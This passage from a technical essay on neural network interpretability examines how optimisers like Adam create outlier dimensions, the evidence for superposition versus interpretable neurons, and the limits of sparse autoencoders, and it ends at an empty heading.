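Rotating the stream doesn't change T, but it can change how T is divided between kurtosis and correlations. If every token has the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), the kurtosis K is 4. Rotating the stream so that every token has (1, 1, 1, 1) lowers K to 1, although the tokens are as similar as before. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained with Adam, the layer with the most extreme outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000. The tokens' vectors were also most alike in that layer, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8. So the model may develop a large component shared by all tokens for reasons unrelated to the axes, and Adam may concentrate that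 component in a few coordinates.

### Training with other optimisers

One can test Adam's role directly by training the same model with an optimiser that does not depend on the axes. Even in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

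Kaul and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's running average of squared gradients but not its running average of gradients. It was only 5.0 with SGD with momentum and 3.2 with plain SGD. But the SGD models trained for eight times as long, and the plain SGD model predicted text considerably worse than the Adam model. These runs alone can't rule out that the outliers are related to fast or successful learning.

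Kaul and colleagues designed an optimiser, OrthoAdam, that addresses this objection. It applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back, much like the (3, 1) calculation. The same model trained with OrthoAdam didn't develop the outliers, and kurtosis fell to 3.0. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was slightly worse, at 26.8 compared with 26.6 for Adam.

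In a model with 125 million parameters, He and colleagues used SOAP, which runs Adam in axes it computes from past gradients. SOAP reduced their version of kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. These kurtosis values cannot be compared with those of Kaul and colleagues, because the minimum here is 1 and a Gaussian stream would not give 3.

They also changed ε to vary how strongly Adam depends on the axes. When ε is large compared with √v, Adam divides by nearly the same number for every weight, so its step is almost proportional to the averaged gradient, as in SGD with momentum. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 in the 125-million-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, where average kurtosis had exceeded 600, the same change kept it below 10 but slowed learning significantly. Outliers shrink as Adam becomes less dependent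 on the axes, as we would expect if that dependence causes them.

### Other causes besides Adam

Per-coordinate gains can bring the outliers back even without Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes. The kurtosis of 3.0 with OrthoAdam came from a model whose normalisation used a single gain for all coordinates. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own gain, kurtosis rose to 381 with RMSNorm and 188 with LayerNorm. This is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding that the outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm, because that change removed the gains but kept Adam.

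Attention also contributes to the outliers, especially those of the first token. In an ordinary attention head, a function called softmax makes the weights on all available tokens sum to 1. Even when no token is useful to the head, the weight must go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the softmax's denominator, which allows the weights to sum to less than 1. In longer training runs with the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, this change alone reduced the first token's kurtosis from 515 to 175, but the kurtosis of the other tokens stayed at about 144. OrthoAdam alone reduced the other tokens' kurtosis from 142 to 20 but left the first token's at 446. With both changes, kurtosis was 10 for the first token and 7 for the others.

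OrthoAdam alone, however, had almost no effect on a Llama 2 model of the same size. Kurtosis for tokens after the first was 169.5, compared with 170.0 for Adam. It fell to 6.9 only when OrthoAdam was combined with the new softmax. This is puzzling, because softmax compares tokens with each other and does not single out any coordinate of the stream. Softmax might explain why a large component exists, but not why it lies along particular axes.

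Muon, a newer optimiser, gives another way to test these causes because it has no preferred axes itself. It updates each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the gradient matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ describes how strongly G stretches different directions, and then uses UVᵀ as the step. If we rotate the axes so that G becomes RG, the step becomes RUVᵀ, which is the original step expressed in the rotated axes.

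In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. In most of the versions trained with the Muon optimizer, they used Adam for the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, because this takes less compute. In two versions they also added a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the final token scores.

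| Weight matrices | Embeddings | Normalisation gains | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | One per coordinate | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | One in total | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | One in total | Yes | 0.04 |

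Switching to Muon for everything except the embeddings barely helped. Embeddings go straight into the stream, so training them with Adam can still give the stream preferred axes. The extra matrices let the embeddings and the stream use different axes, and one can multiply them into the embeddings after training. Using Muon for the embeddings as well reduced kurtosis much more, but not to zero, possibly because of the per-coordinate gains. Park and colleagues did not test Muon throughout with a single gain, so it is unclear whether those two changes would have been enough. Their outlier-free version stayed that way when they trained it on a trillion tokens. Its attention heads still focused heavily on the first tokens, which suggests that this attention pattern doesn't inevitably produce outliers.

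Evidence conflicts on whether Shampoo, an optimiser related to SOAP, reduces outliers. He and colleagues ran AdaFactor, a relative of Adam, in Shampoo's axes and found far fewer outliers than with ordinary AdaFactor. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers and found the largest outliers with Shampoo and the smallest with Muon. It used a different architecture and measured the ratio of the largest value to the median just before the final token scores, whereas He and colleagues measured kurtosis throughout the residual stream. Higher learning rates also increased the ratio for every optimiser, so a ranking of optimisers by outlier size partly reflects the learning rate each one used, as well as whether it depends on the axes.

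Changing the optimiser late in training appears to help much less. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model with Muon after it had been trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and large outliers remained. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that language models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, but slightly higher kurtosis on a fifth. This makes sense if Muon merely doesn't favour any axes, because it then wouldn't particularly tend to remove a preference the model already has.

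### Important axes without a meaning of their own

Much of the work on outliers is motivated by quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Outliers make this harder. With 4 bits, a simple scheme might have 15 evenly spaced levels. If the levels have to run from −20 to 20 to cover an outlier, they are about 2.9 apart, and every value between about −1.4 and 1.4 rounds to zero. For Gaussian values with variance 1, that is roughly 85% of them.

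A method called QuaRot reduces this problem by rotating a trained model before quantising it, which spreads the large values over many coordinates. Park and colleagues tested QuaRot on a model trained with Adam. The model's 4-bit perplexity was 3,723 with other quantisation techniques alone and 16.6 with QuaRot's rotation. For their model without outliers, the rotation made almost no difference, as perplexity was 14.3 without it and 14.4 with it.

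The rotated model computes the same function but no longer has the outlier axes, so explaining what the model does can't require those axes, even if explaining how it was trained does. Performance doesn't seem to require them either. In Park and colleagues' six-way comparison, the version with an excess kurtosis of 0.04 averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks at full precision, compared with 41.5 for the version trained entirely with Adam.

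This is consistent with the damage that Kovaleva and colleagues caused by disabling one or two dimensions. Setting a coordinate to zero removes its contribution, while a rotation keeps the contribution and expresses it in other coordinates. The model can therefore depend on a large component of the stream without depending on the axis where Adam put it. Kaul and colleagues found that the same dimensions have extreme values whatever the input, and they hypothesise that these dimensions do not represent any meaningful input feature.

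### Directions privileged by content

In a forum post about an August 2026 preprint, Guda proposes that some directions might be special because of what the model is computing, not because of how an optimiser stored its weights. Guda removes the direction in the stream that the final matrix associates with the token the model is about to predict, then sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across prompts. The leading group is small, with an effective size of about four dimensions on a set of tightly controlled questions, and it does not grow with the width of the stream.

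In ten instruction-tuned models, Guda then rotated the vectors within a chosen group of directions at every step while the models continued short texts. Rotating within the leading group changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. When Guda used 12 random directions instead, the output first changed after about 23 tokens on average.

These directions are privileged in a different sense from outlier dimensions. They depend on the prompts and the predicted token, and they would rotate with the model if we rotated the whole model. They are therefore compatible with the stream's symmetry and don't provide a fixed set of axes for describing a model.

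The evidence that prediction organises the stream is suggestive at best. Guda emphasises that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, but nearly perpendicular directions are normal in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are typically within about a degree of a right angle. The leading group of directions is also chosen to contain the most variation, so scrambling it would probably disrupt the output more than scrambling random directions, even if its relation to the predicted token didn't matter.

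### Adam also acts along the neuron axes

Each entry of W_in connects one stream coordinate to one neuron, and so does each entry of W_out. Adam scales every entry separately, so it treats both the stream axes and the neuron axes as special. For a single token, the gradient for the entry of W_in that links stream coordinate j to neuron i is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the gradient with respect to the neuron's input before the nonlinearity. Adam's first step changes that input by

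−η sign(δᵢ) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + …),

so every neuron with a nonzero gradient receives a change of the same size. This would be true even if the layer had no nonlinearity at all.

Outliers also occur along these axes. Chavan and colleagues compared the image models CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 and found increasingly extreme values in their MLP layers, including in the output of the first matrix, before the nonlinearity. They attribute this to prolonged training with AdamW. The comparison alone can't establish that, because the models also differ in the amount of data and computing power used to train them.

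If features line up with neurons in a model trained with Adam, the nonlinearity is therefore one possible cause and Adam's per-weight scaling is another. Training with SGD or Muon would help to separate the two, because both treat the neuron axes the same as rotated ones. Any alignment that remained could not come from per-weight scaling.

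## The case against neurons: more features than axes

Suppose that an MLP layer has two neurons and the network uses two concepts, present with strengths p and q. If the first concept has the direction (2, 1) and the second has the direction (1, 2), the activations are

h₁ = 2p + q and h₂ = p + 2q.

Both neurons respond to both concepts, so a description of either neuron has to mention both concepts. But (2h₁ − h₂)/3 equals p and (2h₂ − h₁)/3 equals q, so each concept can be read exactly along a single direction that is not either neuron's axis.

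This objection is much older than the transformer. Arora and colleagues credit Paul Smolensky with the point that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with its neurons. Smolensky's 1986 chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing* is titled "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models". A privileged basis doesn't remove the objection. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues treat such a basis only as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

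A better choice of axes would solve the problem in this example, because there are as many neurons as features. But when there are more features than neurons, no choice of axes can give every feature its own axis.

### Three features in two neurons

Let feature A activate only the first neuron, feature B only the second, and feature C both. When one feature is present with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. Later neurons can tell the three apart by computing

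- A: ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
- B: ReLU(h₂ − h₁)
- C: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

Each formula gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two.

The scheme fails when A and B occur together, because the activations are then (1, 1) and look like C. If A and B are independent and each is present in 1% of inputs, this happens in only 0.01% of them. If C is also present in 1% of inputs, then C is present about 99% of the time when both neurons are active. Other overlaps cause errors too (A and C together make C look twice as strong), but they are just as rare. The network can therefore represent a third feature with very few errors. A and B would be mistaken for C much more often if each were present in half of all inputs, since they would then occur together in a quarter of them, and never if they didn't occur together.

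The nonlinearity makes this possible. Without ReLU, the formula for A would give −1 whenever B was present, and no linear formulas could recover three independent features from two numbers. When Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network to compress and reconstruct its inputs, it kept only as many features as it had dimensions. Adding a ReLU at the output let it keep more if the features were sparse, meaning rarely present. So the kind of function that makes neuron axes special also helps a network represent more features than it has axes.

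### What small networks learn

The three-feature scheme shows that sharing neurons can pay off, but not that training finds such solutions. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network that has a privileged basis in its hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network had to reconstruct ten input features using five neurons. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on each feature counted 0.75 times as much as errors on the one before. For each level of sparsity, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

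As the features became sparser, the neurons went from monosemantic (each responding to one feature) to polysemantic (each responding to several). Some networks had both kinds. In the polysemantic solutions, each feature still typically corresponded to a particular set of neurons, so the privileged basis shaped what the network learned without giving each feature its own neuron.

An important weakness of this network, as its designers point out, is that it doesn't need the ReLU in its hidden layer. If that layer is given biases, training makes them positive, so the neurons operate where ReLU is linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second network to output the absolute value of each input feature, which requires the nonlinearity. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of the 100 features exactly. Each neuron represented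 one feature when features were common, but when features were sparse enough, the network represented more of them than it had neurons.

One of the learned solutions shows how hard it can be to explain neurons one at a time. One of its neurons reads two features, a and b, with weights 2 and −½, and contributes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If a = 0 and b = −1, its activation is ½. It adds the correct 1 to the output for b, and a small error of ¼ to the output for a, which should be 0. If a = 1 and b = 0, its activation is 2. It adds the correct 1 to the output for a, but also 4 to the output for b, which should be 0. A second neuron then subtracts enough from b's output for the final ReLU to turn it into zero, so the first neuron can be understood only together with the second.

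Many neurons in the absolute-value network also had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron looks monosemantic if one examines only its strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues noted that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, but thought it very unclear how far the toy results would generalise.

### Sparse probing in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for shared neurons in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers, called sparse probes, to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. If k = 1 is enough, a single neuron identifies the feature, at least on the test texts.

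They first looked at 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" among other things, but the sum of their activations distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination that the researchers observed.

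This resembles the coding scheme for C, but sharing neurons causes especially little interference here because two different two-token phrases can't end at the same token. Early layers also had the large input weights and strongly negative biases that Gurnee and colleagues expected from superposition. The −1 in the formula for C acts as such a bias, because it prevents a response when only one of the two neurons is active. The weight statistics suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

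In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to contexts such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the same kind of test raised the loss on French text by 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues stressed that it is difficult to prove that a neuron does not also respond to a second, very rare feature.

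Needing several neurons to detect a feature doesn't always indicate superposition. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons because the model has one for living people, one for women and one for soccer, each easy to interpret on its own.

### The one-layer model and its scores

*Towards Monosemanticity* did the most to turn researchers from neurons to learned features. Bricken and colleagues compared the neurons of a one-layer transformer with a dictionary of 4,096 learned features. One of the researchers, who did not know which were which, scored a sample of 162 neurons and features. The score had a maximum of 14 and combined several ratings:

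- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well the next tokens that the unit promotes fit it (0–3)
- whether any promoted tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects (0–1, and only if there were any)
- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, so a neuron could not score well just because its strongest activations looked consistent.

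One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Above an activation of 5, that share rises to 98%. Only one neuron had Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and in only one of them. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mix of non-English languages. Two languages rarely appear at the same point in a text, so they can share neurons with little interference.

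Learned features were also more reproducible. Bricken and colleagues retrained the transformer from different random weights and looked for the closest match to each feature and neuron. The median correlation between matched activations was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, which used GELU instead of ReLU. Of the learned features, 4% were each well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by a group of two to ten neurons, while the remaining 92% were spread over many. Measured by kurtosis, the neuron basis was still privileged. This is direct evidence that the neuron axes can be special in a trained language model even when most of the features a sparse autoencoder finds lie along other directions.

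Neurons in large models may not score as badly. The transformer had only 512 neurons for text in many languages, computer code, scientific citations and much else, so more features may have had to share each neuron than in a large model. The scores also come from one person. Although they are strong evidence about this model, they are weak evidence about models with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

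### Automated explanations and changing datasets

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to explain neurons on a larger scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on text that activated it. A model then used the explanation alone to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI reported that most explanations scored poorly. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

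Researchers on the same project searched for directions that would be easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, then alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to improve the score. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Only about 1.5% of neurons scored higher than 0.718, even on a generous measure whose test text included passages that activated the neuron most strongly. The comparison favours the new directions, since the researchers optimised only those for the score, but it does show that much more explainable directions exist.

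A low score can also result from a poor explainer. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so some low-scoring neurons were probably explainable. High scores weren't reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained and found that their explanations were far from faithful.

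Explanations can also depend on the text researchers use. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons the field moved away from neurons, and cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations changed with the dataset. For example, if a neuron responds to both legal phrases and recipes, court records will suggest one explanation and cookbooks another, each accurate but incomplete.

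Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors", in 300 million tokens of test data. But in 10 billion tokens of training data, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 examples might have called it a German neuron. The same mistake is possible with learned features, because their strongest examples also depend on the text searched.

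### Problems with learned features

Sparse autoencoders do not reproduce a layer's activations exactly, and the errors affect the model's predictions. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's improvement in loss with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072. The baseline for these percentages is a model with no MLP output, so even a rough reconstruction looks good. The researchers acknowledged this and noted that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similar percentages.

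Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, converted the loss into training compute. With one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted into its residual stream, a language model usually predicted no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that the right curve for this conversion is hard to find, so the exact factor is uncertain. The problem gets worse when researchers trace a computation through several layers, because they have to insert several autoencoders.

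The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 they found three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. This is called feature splitting. A small dictionary's features do not always divide neatly into a larger one's, because some merge as well as split. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller dictionaries summarise it, but they conceded that there may be no correct number of features.

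A general feature can also have gaps where a more specific one responds instead, a problem researchers now call feature absorption. The Arabic feature, for example, didn't respond in five cases of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature responded in exactly those cases. Someone who used the first feature to detect Arabic text would miss those five cases.

The sparsity penalty can encourage both problems. Suppose the network represents "the" and "physics" along perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, and both are present with strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each needs two strengths of 1, so its penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature for "the" in physics text, with direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2, reproduces the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The combined feature therefore has a lower penalty, even though the network represents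 the two properties separately. One of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They acknowledged that the penalty might be responsible, but thought the network probably represents some of these combinations. A combined feature can favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics text, whereas separate features can only add their individual effects.

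Even an interpretable feature may reflect the text more than the network. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. The resulting features had a higher median score on the automated test of activations than the trained model's features, largely because many of them responded to a single token. The trained model's features did better when a person scored them, and only those features promoted next tokens that matched their explanations. A feature's effects on the output are therefore much better evidence that the network learned it than a clear set of activating examples.

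### The position in 2026

Most interpretability tools still don't use neurons. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap described the field as relying mainly on learned features, directions in the residual stream and models that describe activations in words. The same month, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) avoided neurons because they can be polysemantic, and replaced parts of GPT-2 with transcoders. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a component's output from its input.

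Cammarata, who helped run the GPT-2 study, now argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, which seriously challenges the early evidence for this view. Some newer results are still evidence against neurons as a compact description. inneratom-ai measured how many of its most active neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew about twentyfold, so the number kept still rose. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an account of a single prediction would get much longer as models grow. These results don't show that learned features would give a shorter account.

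The claim that features outnumber axes is strongest for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. The stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do, because even if each neuron represented exactly one feature, the stream would have too few axes to keep the outputs of all the layers' neurons separate.

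## The case for neurons as units of explanation

If superposition occurs mainly in the residual stream, something else must explain why neurons looked so confusing for so long. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has a working hypothesis that researchers misread their best-known examples and that older architectures did produce messier neurons. In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic followed this with experiments on language models. Most of the case for neurons rests on measurement, and only parts of it need the neuron axes to be privileged.

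### Rereading two classic examples

The Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is number 55 in layer 4e. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata re-examined this neuron's connections with earlier and later neurons and the images that activate it, and found that it detects sharp V shapes that open outwards. Fox faces also activate it, as do some flames and jets of water.

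*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) lists round faces, balls and wheels among the things that suppress the neuron. Inception v1 uses ReLU, so later neurons receive the same zero whether the suppression is weak or strong. The suppression is still useful evidence about what the neuron detects, because wheels would be unlikely to suppress a neuron for cats and cars.

Cammarata blames the original mistake partly on feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. 高 explains that the training images contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur tended to appear in the result whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the method to follow how real images activate the neuron.

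The other example comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Chris Olah and others. A car detector in Inception v1 appeared to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons, and the researchers thought this stored "car" in a form that later neurons could recover. Cammarata's team traced the signal and cut connections to see what changed. They now think the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical-looking objects that face the camera, and that signals for both cars and dogs pass through them on the way to separate circuits. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the supposed hidden combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

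That test of superposition is demanding but fair. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found three neurons in a Pythia model whose summed activations pick out the phrase "social security". This shows that a researcher can read the phrase from the combination, but it doesn't show that a later neuron does. On the other hand, two examples from one vision model are weak evidence about language models.

The rereading doesn't use the privileged basis. One could use the same methods to study a direction halfway between two neurons, and that direction might also detect a shape.

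### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as a replacement for superposition. During training, a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The two theories differ on what a researcher can learn from a neuron's mixture of responses. Under superposition, a network can put two things in one neuron simply because they rarely occur together, so the grouping reveals almost nothing. If the mixture instead arose through recursive generalization, a researcher could discover the reason for each step.

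A patient researcher can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. 高 describes a neuron that starts with yellow canola flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. If the theory allows that many steps, it is hard to name a mixture of responses that would count against it. The order in which responses appear during training is a better test. For example, the explanation of the "diy" neuron would be wrong if the neuron had learned "do it yourself" before "diy". Cammarata says that neurons are now easier to watch as they grow, and that the pattern has held everywhere so far.

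Cammarata also tested how a network copes with too few neurons by cutting layer 3b of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information can't bypass those neurons. The 10 neurons were broader than the originals but still understandable. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle, and two others detected round shapes.

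This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features shared neurons only when those features were rare. Curves are common in photographs, so their theory would predict the least superposition in a layer that mostly represents common shapes. A layer that represents thousands of rare names or phrases would be a harder test.

Linsefors has other reasons to doubt that MLP neurons are in superposition. A network could try to correct the errors that overlapping features cause, but the correction probably isn't worth the resources it would take. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents than neurons in the MLP layers. The prediction applies to well-trained models that are near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need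 to compress anything.

### Clearer neurons from newer architectures

Researchers once estimated that people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer. Cammarata trained an improved version of the same size on the same data and found that 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the improved network as ConvNeXt, a newer design with residual connections.

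Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly understandable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. The proposed explanation is that faults in the old design made the later layers "overflow".

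*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, a vision network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet has no residual connections either, so Cammarata could attribute the neurons' poor results to the same cause.

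But AlexNet and Inception v1 both apply ReLU to every neuron, which makes their neuron axes privileged, and many of their neurons were still hard to interpret. An elementwise nonlinearity is therefore not enough to make neurons understandable, even if Cammarata is right about everything else. The comparison doesn't show what is enough, because ConvNeXt differs from Inception v1 in several ways.

### What the 90% estimate counts

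Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of its neurons' poles mainly do a single job, though many also have minor, related responses. About 7% do two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% remain unexplained. The team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

We can't read the 90% figure as progress over the 2023 OpenAI project, which could interpret only about 1.7% of GPT-2 neurons by its most generous measure. As DeepTech深科技 points out, the two studies used different models, tools and standards.

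The estimate also counts poles rather than neurons, and each gated neuron has two. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated. Separating the poles is reasonable because the neuron adds its output vector at one and subtracts it at the other, but the unit of explanation is then half of a neuron's axis rather than the whole neuron.

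Cammarata acknowledges how much the number of jobs per neuron depends on judgement. For instance, one has to decide whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job. Whether to count weak activations matters even more. A neuron that responds to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these responses gives more jobs per neuron, though most of those jobs will be related.

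Two common cutoffs are a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation and a fixed top percentage of all tokens. They can select very different sets of tokens for a rare concept. If a neuron responds strongly to one token in 10,000, the top 3% of tokens will include about 300 for every one that activates it strongly. Cammarata prefers a cutoff based on each neuron's own range to a single standard for all neurons.

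Tools can also make a neuron's responses seem less related than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analysed only the preceding text. When Cammarata counted only strong activations in some small samples, closer to 97% of cases were free of arbitrary mixtures. inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

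### How many neurons a model needs at once

A description of a neuron's strongest responses is of little use unless strong activations matter more than weak ones. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

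This experiment does depend on the privileged basis. Suppose four neurons have activations (8, 0, 0, 0). Keeping only the largest changes nothing. In suitably rotated axes, the same vector is (4, 4, 4, 4), and keeping one coordinate leaves only a quarter of its squared length. Activations can be sparse along the neuron axes because each neuron has its own gate, which can close while the others stay open.

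Ranking neurons by raw activation can keep one with a tiny effect and remove one with a larger effect, because the size of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. If the researchers ranked neurons this way, ranking them by contribution instead might allow them to remove even more neurons.

It is also unclear whether a 2.9% rise is small. Bushnaq's objection to sparse autoencoders, that a modest increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute, applies to removing neurons too.

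Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token. Inneratom-ai found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons if the shared expert is included, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The other complication is model size. In each of four families of dense models (models without separate experts), larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total.

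| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and 100 times as many parameters, so the number of neuron descriptions needed grows more slowly than the model. Still, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, so a useful explanation has to select the neurons that matter for a particular behaviour. Those may be a tiny fraction of the neurons the model needs to keep its overall loss low. Learned features don't obviously do better, since Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

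Routing may also partly explain why expert neurons look so clean. Inneratom-ai found that their strongest activations fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron that receives only tokens from computer code will look specialized partly because of the sorting. Inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

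### When weak activations matter

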